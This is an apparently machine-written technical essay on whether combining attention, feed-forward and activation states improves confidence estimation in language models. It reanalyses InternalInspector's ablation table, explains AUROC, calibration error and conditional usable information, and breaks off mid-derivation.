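# Does combining several internal-state sources improve confidence estimation in language models?

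## How confidence is read from a model's internal states

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so much research tries to estimate the confidence of each answer, meaning the probability that it is correct. Some methods calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and others prompt the model to state its confidence. Others use the model's internal states, which are the long lists of intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A second, much smaller network, the estimator, is trained to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right. The numbers come in several kinds, called sources, and it is an open empirical question whether an estimator that uses several sources beats one that uses only the best of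 them.

In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question, store an internal state, and mark the answer 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 if it does not. An estimator with hidden layers of 512, 64 and 32 units then uses the stored state to output the probability that the mark is 1. In their main experiments, they train it on the states from 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. The language model itself stays unchanged, and the estimator needs no reference answers after training.

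The marking rule matters because the estimator learns to predict the marks that the rule gives. The containment rule, for example, would mark a response correct even if it mentioned the right city and then rejected it. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, had the model GPT-4o judge the answers instead, because the automatic similarity score used in earlier work performs poorly on Arabic. They call their task hallucination detection, as many researchers do. The set-up is the same, except that the estimator predicts whether an answer is wrong rather than right.

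### One layer of the network

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, an open model that recurs in this literature), and passes it up through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer then works on each token position by itself. Both add something to the vector that arrives from below:

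h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here l is the layer number, and all the vectors are for one token position. h(l−1) is the output of the layer below, a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer, m(l) is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, and h(l) is the input to the next layer. In *InternalInspector I²*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) call h(l) the activation state, a(l) the attention state and m(l) the feed-forward state. Other researchers call h(l) the hidden state or the residual stream.

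The short equation omits the order in which the sublayers run. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version, in which the attention sublayer receives a rescaled copy of h(l−1) and the feed-forward sublayer receives a rescaled copy of h(l−1) + a(l). So m(l) depends on a(l), and h(l) is a sum that includes both. The three sources therefore overlap from the start.

Three vectors of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers come to 393,216 numbers for a single token. That is a lot of input for a small estimator with a few thousand training examples, so most designs either read part of it or compress it. Yang and colleagues convert each vector into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, using the model's own output step as if the network ended there. They keep only the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, which leaves 84 numbers for the 28 layers of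 Qwen2.5-7B.

### Which layer and which token

The other way to reduce an estimator's input is to use only one vector. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used SAPLMA, an estimator that reads one layer's activations at the final word of a statement. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and always tested SAPLMA on a topic left out of its training. With the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

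Azaria and Mitchell found that the best layer was the 20th of 32 in OPT-6.7b and the 16th in Llama-2-7B. When they tested sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, however, the 28th layer performed best, and they said they had no good guess as to why. Later work tends to choose the layer by search. *DRIFT* (2026) reports separate detectors for every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with the best results around layer 20, and *LUMOS* (2026) describes a sweep over layers that selects the one that performs best on a held-out development set.

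Researchers also choose which token to read. An estimator can use the last token of the prompt, the last token of the answer, or an average over all the answer's tokens. The first option predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while the other two assess an answer it has already given. Ni and colleagues compared all three at a middle layer. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the estimator correctly judged whether the model's answer was right 62.9% of the time from the last prompt token, 68.1% from the last answer token and 68.7% from the average. For Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, the prompt token did best at 79.3%, compared with 75.1% for the last answer token and 77.8% for the average. Token position can therefore account for some of the difference between two studies' results, even if both report on "feed-forward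 states".

### Three things called attention

An attention sublayer has several parallel heads. Each head computes a weight for every token available to it, then takes the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. The sublayer projects each head's result back to full width and adds the projections to give a(l). Researchers have taken signals from every stage of this process, and their tables label all of them "attention".

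Both Beigi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use the attention state a(l), which sums the outputs of a layer's attention heads after projection. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead trained a linear probe on each head's output before the projection, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Probes on many heads in LLaMA-7B did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. An estimator that uses only a(l) therefore receives the outputs of informative and uninformative heads already added together.

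The remaining usage concerns the attention weights themselves. Alansari and colleagues measure how the pattern of weights changes between layers. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses, among other signals, how widely the weights spread over a source document. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) describes a detector whose features also come from attention weights. The weights show how much a head draws on each token, but not what information it takes from them. The output vectors carry that information.

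A finding about one of these quantities may fail for another. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) tests two methods on the same three vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) and the same two benchmarks. In its re-implementation of an older method, which reads the output of the whole attention block, attention beat hidden states in five of the six model-benchmark pairs. In its own method, which reads individual attention heads, hidden states beat attention in five of the six. The methods also read different tokens and use different classifiers, and several of the gaps are small, so the different meanings of "attention" cannot fully explain the reversal. Still, merging the two sets of results under one heading would be misleading.

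### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

Suppose a model has given ten answers, five right and five wrong, and an estimator has assigned a confidence to each.

| Confidence range | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | none | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
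| 0.7 to 0.8 | none | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | none | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Accuracy at a 0.5 threshold treats every confidence above 0.5 as a prediction of "right" and counts how many predictions match the marks. All ten confidences lie above 0.5, so the estimator calls everything right and scores 5 out of 10, no better than a coin. (This is the estimator's accuracy at predicting marks. The model's own accuracy on the questions is a separate number, and the two are easy to confuse in a table.)

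AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, not on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random confidence scores give about 0.5. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the right answer at 0.84 and the wrong one at 0.86, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

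Expected calibration error (ECE) instead measures how closely confidence matches the share of right answers. Among answers with a confidence near 0.75, for example, about three quarters should be right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. For the table, this gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.37, which is very poor, since a perfect score is zero.

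So the same ten numbers rank the answers almost perfectly but are badly calibrated. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase accuracy from 5 to 9 out of 10 without changing the estimator. Conversely, an estimator that gives 0.5 to all ten answers is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC of 0.5 means it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

SAPLMA shows the same pattern on real data, though less starkly. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, the 28th-layer estimator had an AUROC of 0.761 but an accuracy of only 0.636 at the 0.5 threshold. SAPLMA classified roughly 70% of the sentences as true, while human judges accepted 48.6%. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, which averaged about 0.88, and accuracy on the other 70% was 0.713.

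Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on how often the model is right. In the experiments of Ni and colleagues, Llama-2-7B answered 19.9% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so an estimator that called every answer wrong would have scored 80.1%. Their trained estimators scored slightly less, between 79.2% and 79.9%. On MMLU, where the model got 42.2% right, calling every answer wrong would have scored 57.8%. The trained estimators scored between 62.9% and 68.7%, so they had learned something there.

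### The seven configurations

An ablation table lists a method's scores after its designers have removed parts of it, in this case sources of internal states. Three sources allow seven configurations: attention, feed-forward or activation states alone, each pair of these, and all three together. The researchers train a new estimator for each configuration and score it on the same test questions.

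The measured gain from combining sources depends on which scores in such a table are compared. Suppose attention scores 0.70 alone, activation 0.74, feed-forward 0.75, and all three together 0.76. The full set beats attention by 0.06 but beats feed-forward, the best single source, by only 0.01. The smaller difference is the one that matters when deciding whether to read three sources or one. Subtracting a pair's score from the full set's score gives the amount the third source adds to the other two, which can be close to zero even when that source scores well alone.

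Some studies test how much a group of features matters without retraining the estimator. Alansari and colleagues train on each group alone, but they also shuffle one group's values across the test examples and record how far AUROC falls. The fall measures how much the trained estimator depends on that group. A large fall does not prove that the group was needed, because an estimator trained without it might have found the same information in the other features and performed almost as well.

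### From one layer to several sources

Azaria and Mitchell listed fusing several layers as future work, but their one-layer design is still in use. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) includes it as a comparison method, with versions for the middle, upper-middle and final layers, and uses its output probability as the confidence score. By then, Beigi and colleagues had already combined all three sources across all layers, and other groups have since built their own combinations.

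Recent results are mixed on whether combining internal-state sources helps. Yang and colleagues tested three language models on four question-answering benchmarks. Adding either attention or feed-forward entropies to those of the residual stream raised AUROC in all twelve cases, and using all three raised it further in every case. These gains are very consistent, but they come from entropies and provide little evidence about the full vectors. Alansari and colleagues found that hidden-state features were the strongest group in most settings, and that attention features made a real difference only for particular models and particular changes of language.

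Miyazato and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks and found that hidden states alone usually scored higher than the combination of head outputs and hidden states, which they had expected to do best. Hidden states alone scored higher for all three models on MMMU-Pro, for instance 0.826 against 0.802 with Pixtral-12B, and for one model on CRAG-MM. For the other two models on CRAG-MM, the combination beat the best single source by 0.003 and 0.001 in AUROC, but scores varied by about 0.02 from one run to the next.

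## Reading a published comparison of sources

Beigi and colleagues published the InternalInspector method in 2024 with an ablation table covering all seven configurations on six datasets. The table covers only Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, so its results may not apply to current models. It is still good for practice because readers can draw quite different conclusions from the same 42 scores about how much a second or third source helps.

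For each question, Beigi and colleagues record the attention, feed-forward and activation states at the last input token in all 32 layers. They stack each source's vectors into a sheet with 32 rows and 4,096 columns, then combine the three sheets like the red, green and blue channels of an image. ResNet18, an image-recognition network, condenses the result into a short vector, which a small classifier converts into a confidence estimate. A contrastive term in the training loss penalises the network for giving right and wrong answers similar vectors. The researchers also derive a lower bound on how much information the states add about correctness beyond the question and answer, but the bound covers all the states together, so it doesn't show whether three sources work better than one.

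The six datasets fall into three groups. The factual recall group contains TriviaQA and MMLU. The commonsense reasoning group contains CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The reading group contains SQuAD, whose answers appear in a passage that comes with the question, and OpenBookQA, which has science questions such as whether a suit of armor can conduct electricity. The researchers train a separate estimator on each dataset's training split and score it on the test split.

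The scores are accuracies at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Feed-forward | Attention | Activation | Feed-forward + activation | Feed-forward + attention | Attention + activation | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.703 | 0.504 | 0.627 | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| MMLU | 0.717 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.673 | 0.815 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.763 |
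| BoolQ | 0.693 | 0.592 | 0.650 | 0.739 | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.812 |
| SQuAD | 0.615 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.807 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.577 | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.615 | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.791 |

Beigi and colleagues changed none of these numbers between their preprint of June 2024 and the published version.

### The full set against everything else

The full set has the highest score in every row. Its lead over the best single source is smallest on TriviaQA, at 4.8 points (a point is 0.01 of accuracy), and largest on CommonsenseQA, at 12.9. Its lead over the best pair ranges from 2.7 points on TriviaQA to 7.3 on BoolQ. Feed-forward is the best single source on the four factual and commonsense datasets, and attention is the best on the two reading datasets. Activation, the source that SAPLMA uses, is not the best single source on any of them.

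These leads are much smaller than the improvement of up to 20.4% that Beigi and colleagues highlight in their introduction. That figure is the average lead, in points, over SAPLMA on the two commonsense datasets. But SAPLMA in this comparison reads only the final layer and uses a simpler network, so the 20.4 points reflect extra layers and a different estimator as well as extra sources. InternalInspector's lead over its own best single source averages 12.4 points on the same two datasets, so the other 8 points don't come from combining sources.

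It also helps to check whether the single sources beat a method that reads no internal states. On CommonsenseQA, the three sources score between 0.602 and 0.634, below the 0.667 of temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The full set's 12.9-point lead over the best single source on this dataset, the largest in the table, is therefore a lead over a weak competitor, and its lead over temperature scaling is 9.6 points.

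The table also shows how much accuracy falls when one source is removed from the full set. Averaged over the six datasets, accuracy falls by 11.8 points without feed-forward states, by 9.3 without attention states and by 6.5 without activation states. Yet activation states alone average 0.632, more than the 0.611 of attention states. A source's accuracy on its own therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it adds to the others. The most extreme case is TriviaQA, where attention states alone have an accuracy of 0.504, about chance level for an even mix of right and wrong answers, but adding them to the other two sources raises accuracy by 2.7 points.

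### Why pairs are less reliable

Combining two sources beats the best single source much less often than combining three does. The next table shows each pair's lead, in points, over the best single source on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Best single source | Feed-forward + attention | Feed-forward + activation | Attention + activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Feed-forward | +0.8 | +2.1 | −9.0 |
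| MMLU | Feed-forward | +5.8 | +5.0 | −4.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Feed-forward | +5.8 | +7.4 | −1.5 |
| BoolQ | Feed-forward | −0.9 | +4.6 | −5.5 |
| SQuAD | Attention | +4.3 | −10.0 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Attention | +1.2 | −9.2 | +2.0 |

Twelve of the 18 pairs include the best single source for their dataset, and 11 of those beat it. The exception is feed-forward with attention on BoolQ, which falls 0.9 points below it. The other six pairs, one on each dataset, combine the two weaker sources, and all of them fall below the best one. On SQuAD, a developer who replaced attention with the other two sources would lose 10 points.

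In four cases, a pair scores below the better of its two sources. This happens for attention with activation on TriviaQA (0.613, against 0.627 for activation alone) and BoolQ (0.638 against 0.650), for feed-forward with attention on BoolQ (0.684 against 0.693), and for feed-forward with activation on OpenBookQA (0.615 against 0.635). Adding a source can lower the score because the estimator has to learn from a limited set of examples which inputs to ignore, and it may pick up accidental patterns in the unhelpful ones instead. But all four shortfalls are at most 2 points, and chance could explain any of them.

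The BoolQ results are the strangest in the table. Adding attention states to either feed-forward states or activation states alone lowers accuracy slightly, but adding them to both together raises it from 0.739 to 0.812. Perhaps attention states are informative on this dataset only when combined with both of the others. But one unlucky training run for feed-forward with attention, or one lucky run for the full set, could also explain much of the pattern, and the paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

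On average, adding a third source helps slightly more than adding a second, despite how much the three overlap. Going from the best single source to the best pair adds 4.4 points, and going from the best pair to all three adds 4.9.

Beigi and colleagues write that combining types of state "often yields improvements over using either type of internal states alone". If "either type" means the members of a pair, "often" is fair, because 14 of the 18 pairs beat both of their members. Only 11 of the 18 beat the best single source on their dataset, which is weaker support for the claim. They also write that estimators with all the states "consistently deliver optimal performance", which is accurate for these six datasets, since the full set scored best on each. Their description of integrating different types as "necessary" is too strong, because six wins on one model don't show that a good estimator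 needs all three sources.

Later results only partly support the word "consistently". The full set of entropies performed best in all twelve cases that Yang and colleagues tested. But in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), an estimator that combined hidden states with attention maps for Qwen3 1.7B only matched the best result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### Three comparators

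There are three reasonable comparators for the full set, and the published table has enough numbers to compute two of them.

One baseline is the best single source for each dataset, chosen after seeing the test scores. The full set beats it by 9.3 points on average, misjudging about 210 answers in 1,000 compared with about 303. This comparison is useful to someone who already knows which source suits their task and wants to know whether adding the others would help. It somewhat favors the single source, because choosing the highest of three test scores also selects for good luck.

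The full set can also be compared with a single source used for every dataset. Feed-forward is the best single source, with an average accuracy of 0.657, which is 13.3 points below the full set. The extra 4 points all come from reading comprehension, where feed-forward trails the full set by 19.2 points on SQuAD and 21.4 on OpenBookQA. The 13.3-point lead is the relevant figure for a developer who wants one design for every kind of question and can't find out in advance which source suits which kind. It still involves a little hindsight, because choosing feed-forward as the best fixed source also relies on the test scores. A developer who had chosen activation states would have been 15.8 points behind the full set.

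The most realistic comparison is with a source chosen on validation data, meaning labelled examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set, because a developer must choose using examples from their own task before seeing any test results. Beigi and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they mention only training and test splits. A source chosen this way can't score higher on the test set than the best source in hindsight, so the full set's average lead would be at least 9.3 points. The lead would probably not be much larger, because the best source is more than 4 points ahead of the runner-up on every dataset except CommonsenseQA, where feed-forward leads activation by only 1.7. If a developer chose activation there and the best source on every other dataset, the average lead would rise to 9.6 points.

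| What the full set is up against | Average accuracy | Full set's average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair for each dataset, in hindsight | 0.741 | 4.9 |
| Feed-forward + attention everywhere | 0.725 | 6.5 |
| Best single source for each dataset, in hindsight | 0.697 | 9.3 |
| Feed-forward everywhere | 0.657 | 13.3 |
| Activation everywhere | 0.632 | 15.8 |
| Attention everywhere | 0.611 | 17.9 |
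| Single source chosen on validation data | not reported | at least 9.3 |

Using feed-forward and attention together on every dataset gives better average results than picking the best single source for each dataset. In every row of the original table, the best single source is one of these two, so a developer who uses both doesn't need to know which is better. The pair achieves about half of the full set's advantage over feed-forward alone.

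### What is missing from the table

Beigi and colleagues report an expected calibration error for the full set of between 0.051 and 0.098, depending on the dataset. They give no calibration error for smaller configurations and no AUROC for any configuration. A low accuracy may therefore reflect only a badly placed threshold. For example, an estimator using attention states might rank TriviaQA answers fairly well and still have an accuracy of 0.504. The table also omits the share of answers that Llama-2-7B got right, so readers can't tell how accurate an estimator would be if it gave every answer the same label.

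Each cell holds one number, with no spread over seeds and no test-set size. A gap of 0.8 points, such as the lead of feed-forward with attention over feed-forward alone on TriviaQA, is 8 answers in a test set of 1,000 questions and 80 in one of 10,000. The paper's only evidence about run-to-run noise is indirect. Beigi and colleagues retrained the full-set estimator on 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the training data, and accuracy rose at all 24 steps up to 100%, sometimes by only 0.4 points. Large random swings would probably have caused a drop somewhere. But this evidence covers only the full-set estimator, and it would be weaker if all the runs shared a seed.

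In the same experiment, cutting the training data to 60% lowers the full set's score by 9.3 points on average, as much as cutting the three sources down to the best one. With 60% of the data, the full set scores lower on TriviaQA, SQuAD and OpenBookQA than the best single source does with all of it. With 80%, it is ahead on all six datasets again. These comparisons are unfair to the full set, because the single source would also lose accuracy with fewer examples, and the researchers didn't measure how much. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the full set would keep its lead when there are few labelled answers. An estimator with three times as many inputs may well need more examples to use them.

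The source ablation also leaves the choice of layers untested, since it always uses all 32. In a separate ablation, Beigi and colleagues kept all three sources but restricted the estimator to five shallow, five middle or five deep layers. The middle layers (13 to 17) generally did best of the three, though using all 32 did better still. They didn't vary sources and layers together, for example by training on feed-forward states from the middle layers alone. So the "best single source" in this table is the best when all 32 layers are used, and it might have done better with a different choice of layers.

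Results for all seven configurations are available only for Llama-2-7B. The published version adds results for Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but only for the full set. The tests of transfer to new datasets also use only the full set.

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran InternalInspector on five vision-language models with five seeds each. They trained it on 20,000 questions about images and tested it on seven datasets, six of which it had not seen in training. Its AUROC averaged 0.749, against 0.766 for a small network that reads one hidden-state vector. The small network scored higher on three of the five models. InternalInspector was better calibrated on average, with an expected calibration error of 0.083 against 0.093. These results don't isolate the effect of combining sources, because the two estimators differ in much more than what they read. They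 also searched for a good network shape for the single-vector estimator but kept InternalInspector's published design. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the best single-source score in the 2024 table, because Beigi and colleagues may not have tuned that estimator as carefully as someone who planned to use only that source would.

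## What a second source can add

A second source can help an estimator by providing information about correctness that the first source lacks, or by providing the same information in a form that a small network can use more easily. For attention, feed-forward and activation states, the layer equation largely rules out the first possibility.

### Two stacks determine the third

Call the vectors of one source at all layers, for one token position, its stack. An estimator that reads the activation and attention stacks can rearrange the layer equation to

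m(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) − a(l)

and so get the feed-forward states by subtraction. Swapping a and m gives the attention states in the same way. From the attention and feed-forward stacks, the activation states follow as a running total:

h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

Here h(0) is the token embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer. In Llama-2-7B it depends only on the token, so if every prompt ends with the same token, h(0) at the final position is constant.

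Given the embedding, any two stacks therefore determine the third, apart from rounding error. If all three outperform a pair, the third can't have added new information. Either it made existing information easier to extract, or the gain is noise. This applies to InternalInspector, whose full set outperforms the best pair.

Someone with the model's weights can compute the other two stacks from the attention stack alone. The only input to a feed-forward sublayer is a rescaled copy of h(l−1) + a(l), so h(0) and a(1) give the input to the first one. Running that sublayer gives m(1), and adding h(0), a(1) and m(1) gives h(1). The same steps work for each later layer. On TriviaQA, an estimator trained on attention states scored 0.504, even though those states contained all the information in the other two stacks. To extract that information, the estimator would have needed its own copy of all 32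 feed-forward sublayers.

The subtraction needs neighbouring layers, so an estimator that reads only a(16) and h(16) can't calculate m(16) by subtraction, because it doesn't have h(15). The equation also doesn't hold for summaries of the vectors. The entropies in TriLens, for example, don't add up as the vectors do, so a third set of entropies can contain information that the first two lack.

### One vector determines the whole prompt

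The sources overlap even more than the layer equation suggests. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one over a model's random initial weights, no two prompts within its context length produce the same final activation state at the last token. This property, called injectivity, means that the state identifies the entire prompt.

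The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, because every component of the network is real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, where randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They then show that a step of gradient descent can't move a region of weights with positive volume into that set, so training doesn't create collisions, in which two prompts have the same state.

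The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer, real-analytic activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Llama-2's activation function is real-analytic. But the proof covers only plain and mini-batch gradient descent, and developers usually train large models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Collisions are possible in principle, for instance if someone gives two vocabulary items the same embedding.

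The experiments therefore matter as much as the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either.

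*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers aren't strictly invertible, because their components can map different vectors to the same output. They are invertible only when the inputs are restricted to actual text. This is enough for confidence estimation, since the estimator only receives states that a text produced.

The last-token state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every other state, head output and attention weight in the same model. In principle, one vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B therefore contains all the information in the 393,216 numbers that InternalInspector takes as input. That doesn't mean a confidence estimator can use it. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, but it needs the states at every token position of a layer, and it runs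 the model on candidate tokens until one matches. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. Even recovering the question wouldn't show whether the answer is right, since a small network can't judge an answer from the question's text alone.

### The bound behind InternalInspector

Beigi and colleagues support their method with a lower bound from information theory. Let X be the question, Y the model's answer, Θ the internal states, K(X) the true answer, and C a variable that is 1 if Y is correct and 0 if not. The conditional mutual information I(C; Θ | X, Y) measures how much the states reduce uncertainty about correctness for someone who already knows the question and the answer. The bound is

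I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε

It has two premises. Once X is known, the states must tell at least Δ more about the true answer than the model's output does:

I(Θ; K(X) | X) − I(Y; K(X) | X) ≥ Δ

And once X, Y and C are known, the remaining uncertainty about the true answer must be at most ε. The inequality follows from these premises, but Δ can't be positive.

InternalInspector reads the states Θ at the last input token. In a fixed model, the same prompt X always produces the same states there, so X determines Θ. Once X is known, Θ has no uncertainty left, and I(Θ; K(X) | X) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so the difference in the premise is zero or less, and so is Δ. The left side of the bound is also zero because X determines Θ. The bound therefore shows only that zero is at least as large as some number that is zero or negative.

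Δ is still at most zero when the states come from the last token of the answer. Those states depend on X and Y together, so for a known X they can't contain more information about the true answer than Y does.

In their appendix, Beigi and colleagues treat a simplified feature of the states as deterministic for a fixed model. They get a positive amount of information by assuming that the uncertainty about C given X and Y is log 2, or one bit, because half the answers in the dataset are right. But one bit is the uncertainty for someone who hasn't seen the question and answer. Under a fixed marking rule, a particular question and answer determine whether the answer is correct.

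Δ could be positive if an observer treated both the facts of the world and the model's weights as unknown. The weights come from training on text about the world, so states calculated with unknown weights could carry information about unknown facts. But this doesn't apply to someone who trains an estimator on one fixed model, so the bound gives no reason to expect a gain from internal states, though the experimental scores don't depend on the bound.

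### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the probabilities could work out. Such an observer wouldn't need a confidence estimator. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this observer with a limited family of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. Applied to a source A and correctness C, their definitions are:

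H_V(C | A) = the lowest average log loss that estimators in V can reach by reading A

I_V(A → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | A)

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the estimator gave to the actual outcome, and H_V(C) is the lowest average loss without any source. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon information. If V is a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which hold as much Shannon information as the plain text but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Decryption creates usable information about the message, and the layers of a language model can likewise create usable information about correctness. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a representation with a lot of total information but little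 that is usable, because it encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs:

I_V(B → C | A) = H_V(C | A) − H_V(C | A, B)

The decision to add source B to source A should depend on how far B lowers the best loss that a given family of estimators can reach with A alone. To estimate this, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on A joined to B and another on A joined to a block of zeros, then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's.

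Researchers had more commonly trained one probe on each representation and subtracted the scores. That understates what representation B adds to representation A when B lacks information A already supplies. Suppose A encodes word identity, and B encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on B alone does badly, yet B supplies what a probe on A is missing. Hewitt and colleagues compared separate and combined probes on ELMo, an early language model. With separate probes, the first layer scored 0.20 bits above the word embeddings for coarse parts of speech, and the second layer scored 0.16 bits above them. When the probes also received the word embeddings, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the gap between them.

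In an ablation table, subtracting the score for two sources from the score for all three shows how much the third source adds to the other two. This is a rough form of conditional probing that uses accuracy instead of log loss. A source's contribution to the others can differ from its performance alone, so attention states can look useless by themselves on TriviaQA and still improve accuracy when added to the other two sources.

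Conditional usable information depends on the family of estimators as well as on the sources. Suppose A is a number, B is its square, and an answer is correct whenever A is far from zero in either direction. B contains no new information, but a linear estimator needs it to predict correctness, while a network with a hidden layer can use A alone. Suppose instead that A and B are independent coin flips and the answer is correct when they match. Neither predicts correctness alone. A linear estimator gets nothing useful from the two together, but a network with a hidden layer can predict correctness perfectly from them.

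For the three stacks, some of these quantities are known without an experiment. Any weighted sum of all three stacks can be rewritten as a weighted sum of two of them plus a term for the embedding. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a fully connected network starts with many such sums, so if the embedding is constant, the third stack adds no usable information for either estimator. Any measured gain must then come from the training process, for example from a penalty on large weights that makes some solutions easier to reach.

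The case is less clear for InternalInspector's convolutional encoder, which starts with weighted sums over small patches of neighbouring layers, across all the sources it receives. Two neighbouring layers are enough to recover a feed-forward or attention state by subtraction, but recovering an activation state from the other two sources means adding up as many as 32 layers. Activation states should therefore be the hardest source to do without, yet removing them lowers average accuracy the least in the ablation table. Perhaps each sublayer's contribution is so small relative to the running total that the encoder rarely learns the right subtraction. Whatever the cause, the gains seem to reflect what the encoder learned from a limited set of examples more than what it could represent.

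Hewitt and colleagues also prove that I_V(B → C | A) is never negative, provided that the family includes estimators that ignore B. A convolutional network can ignore B by setting its first-layer weights for that source to zero. A pair can still score below one of its members, as four pairs do in InternalInspector's table, even though the extra source removes no information. In that case, either training failed to find a solution that was available, accuracy moved differently from log loss, or the test sample happened to favor the single source.

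Some methods of combining inputs cannot ignore a weaker one. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Gijs van Dijk averaged a feature of the attention weights over different parts of the text. The AUROC was 0.767 for the prompt tokens, 0.871 for the answer tokens and 0.822 for both together. The combined average had to include the prompt tokens, which diluted the better signal from the answer tokens.

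### How large the gain can be

A simple model shows how the gain from a second source depends on its overlap with the first. Suppose one estimator scores each answer using source A, and another does so using source B. Among wrong answers, both scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among right answers, only the means differ. They are d1 for source A and d2 for source B, where d1 is at least as large as d2. The two scores have correlation ρ among right answers and the same correlation among wrong answers.

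For a score with separation d, take one right and one wrong answer at random. The difference between their scores has mean d and variance 2, so the right answer ranks higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To combine the scores, first subtract from B's score the part that A's score predicts, which is ρ times A's score. The remainder is uncorrelated with A's score within each class. Its mean among right answers is d2 − ρd1 and its variance is 1 − ρ², so its separation in units of its own standard deviation is (d2 − ρd1)/√(1 − ρ²). For uncorrelated scores, the squared separation of the best weighted sum is the sum of the squared separations. The best linear combination therefore has

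d² = d1² + (d2 − ρd1)²/(1 − ρ²)

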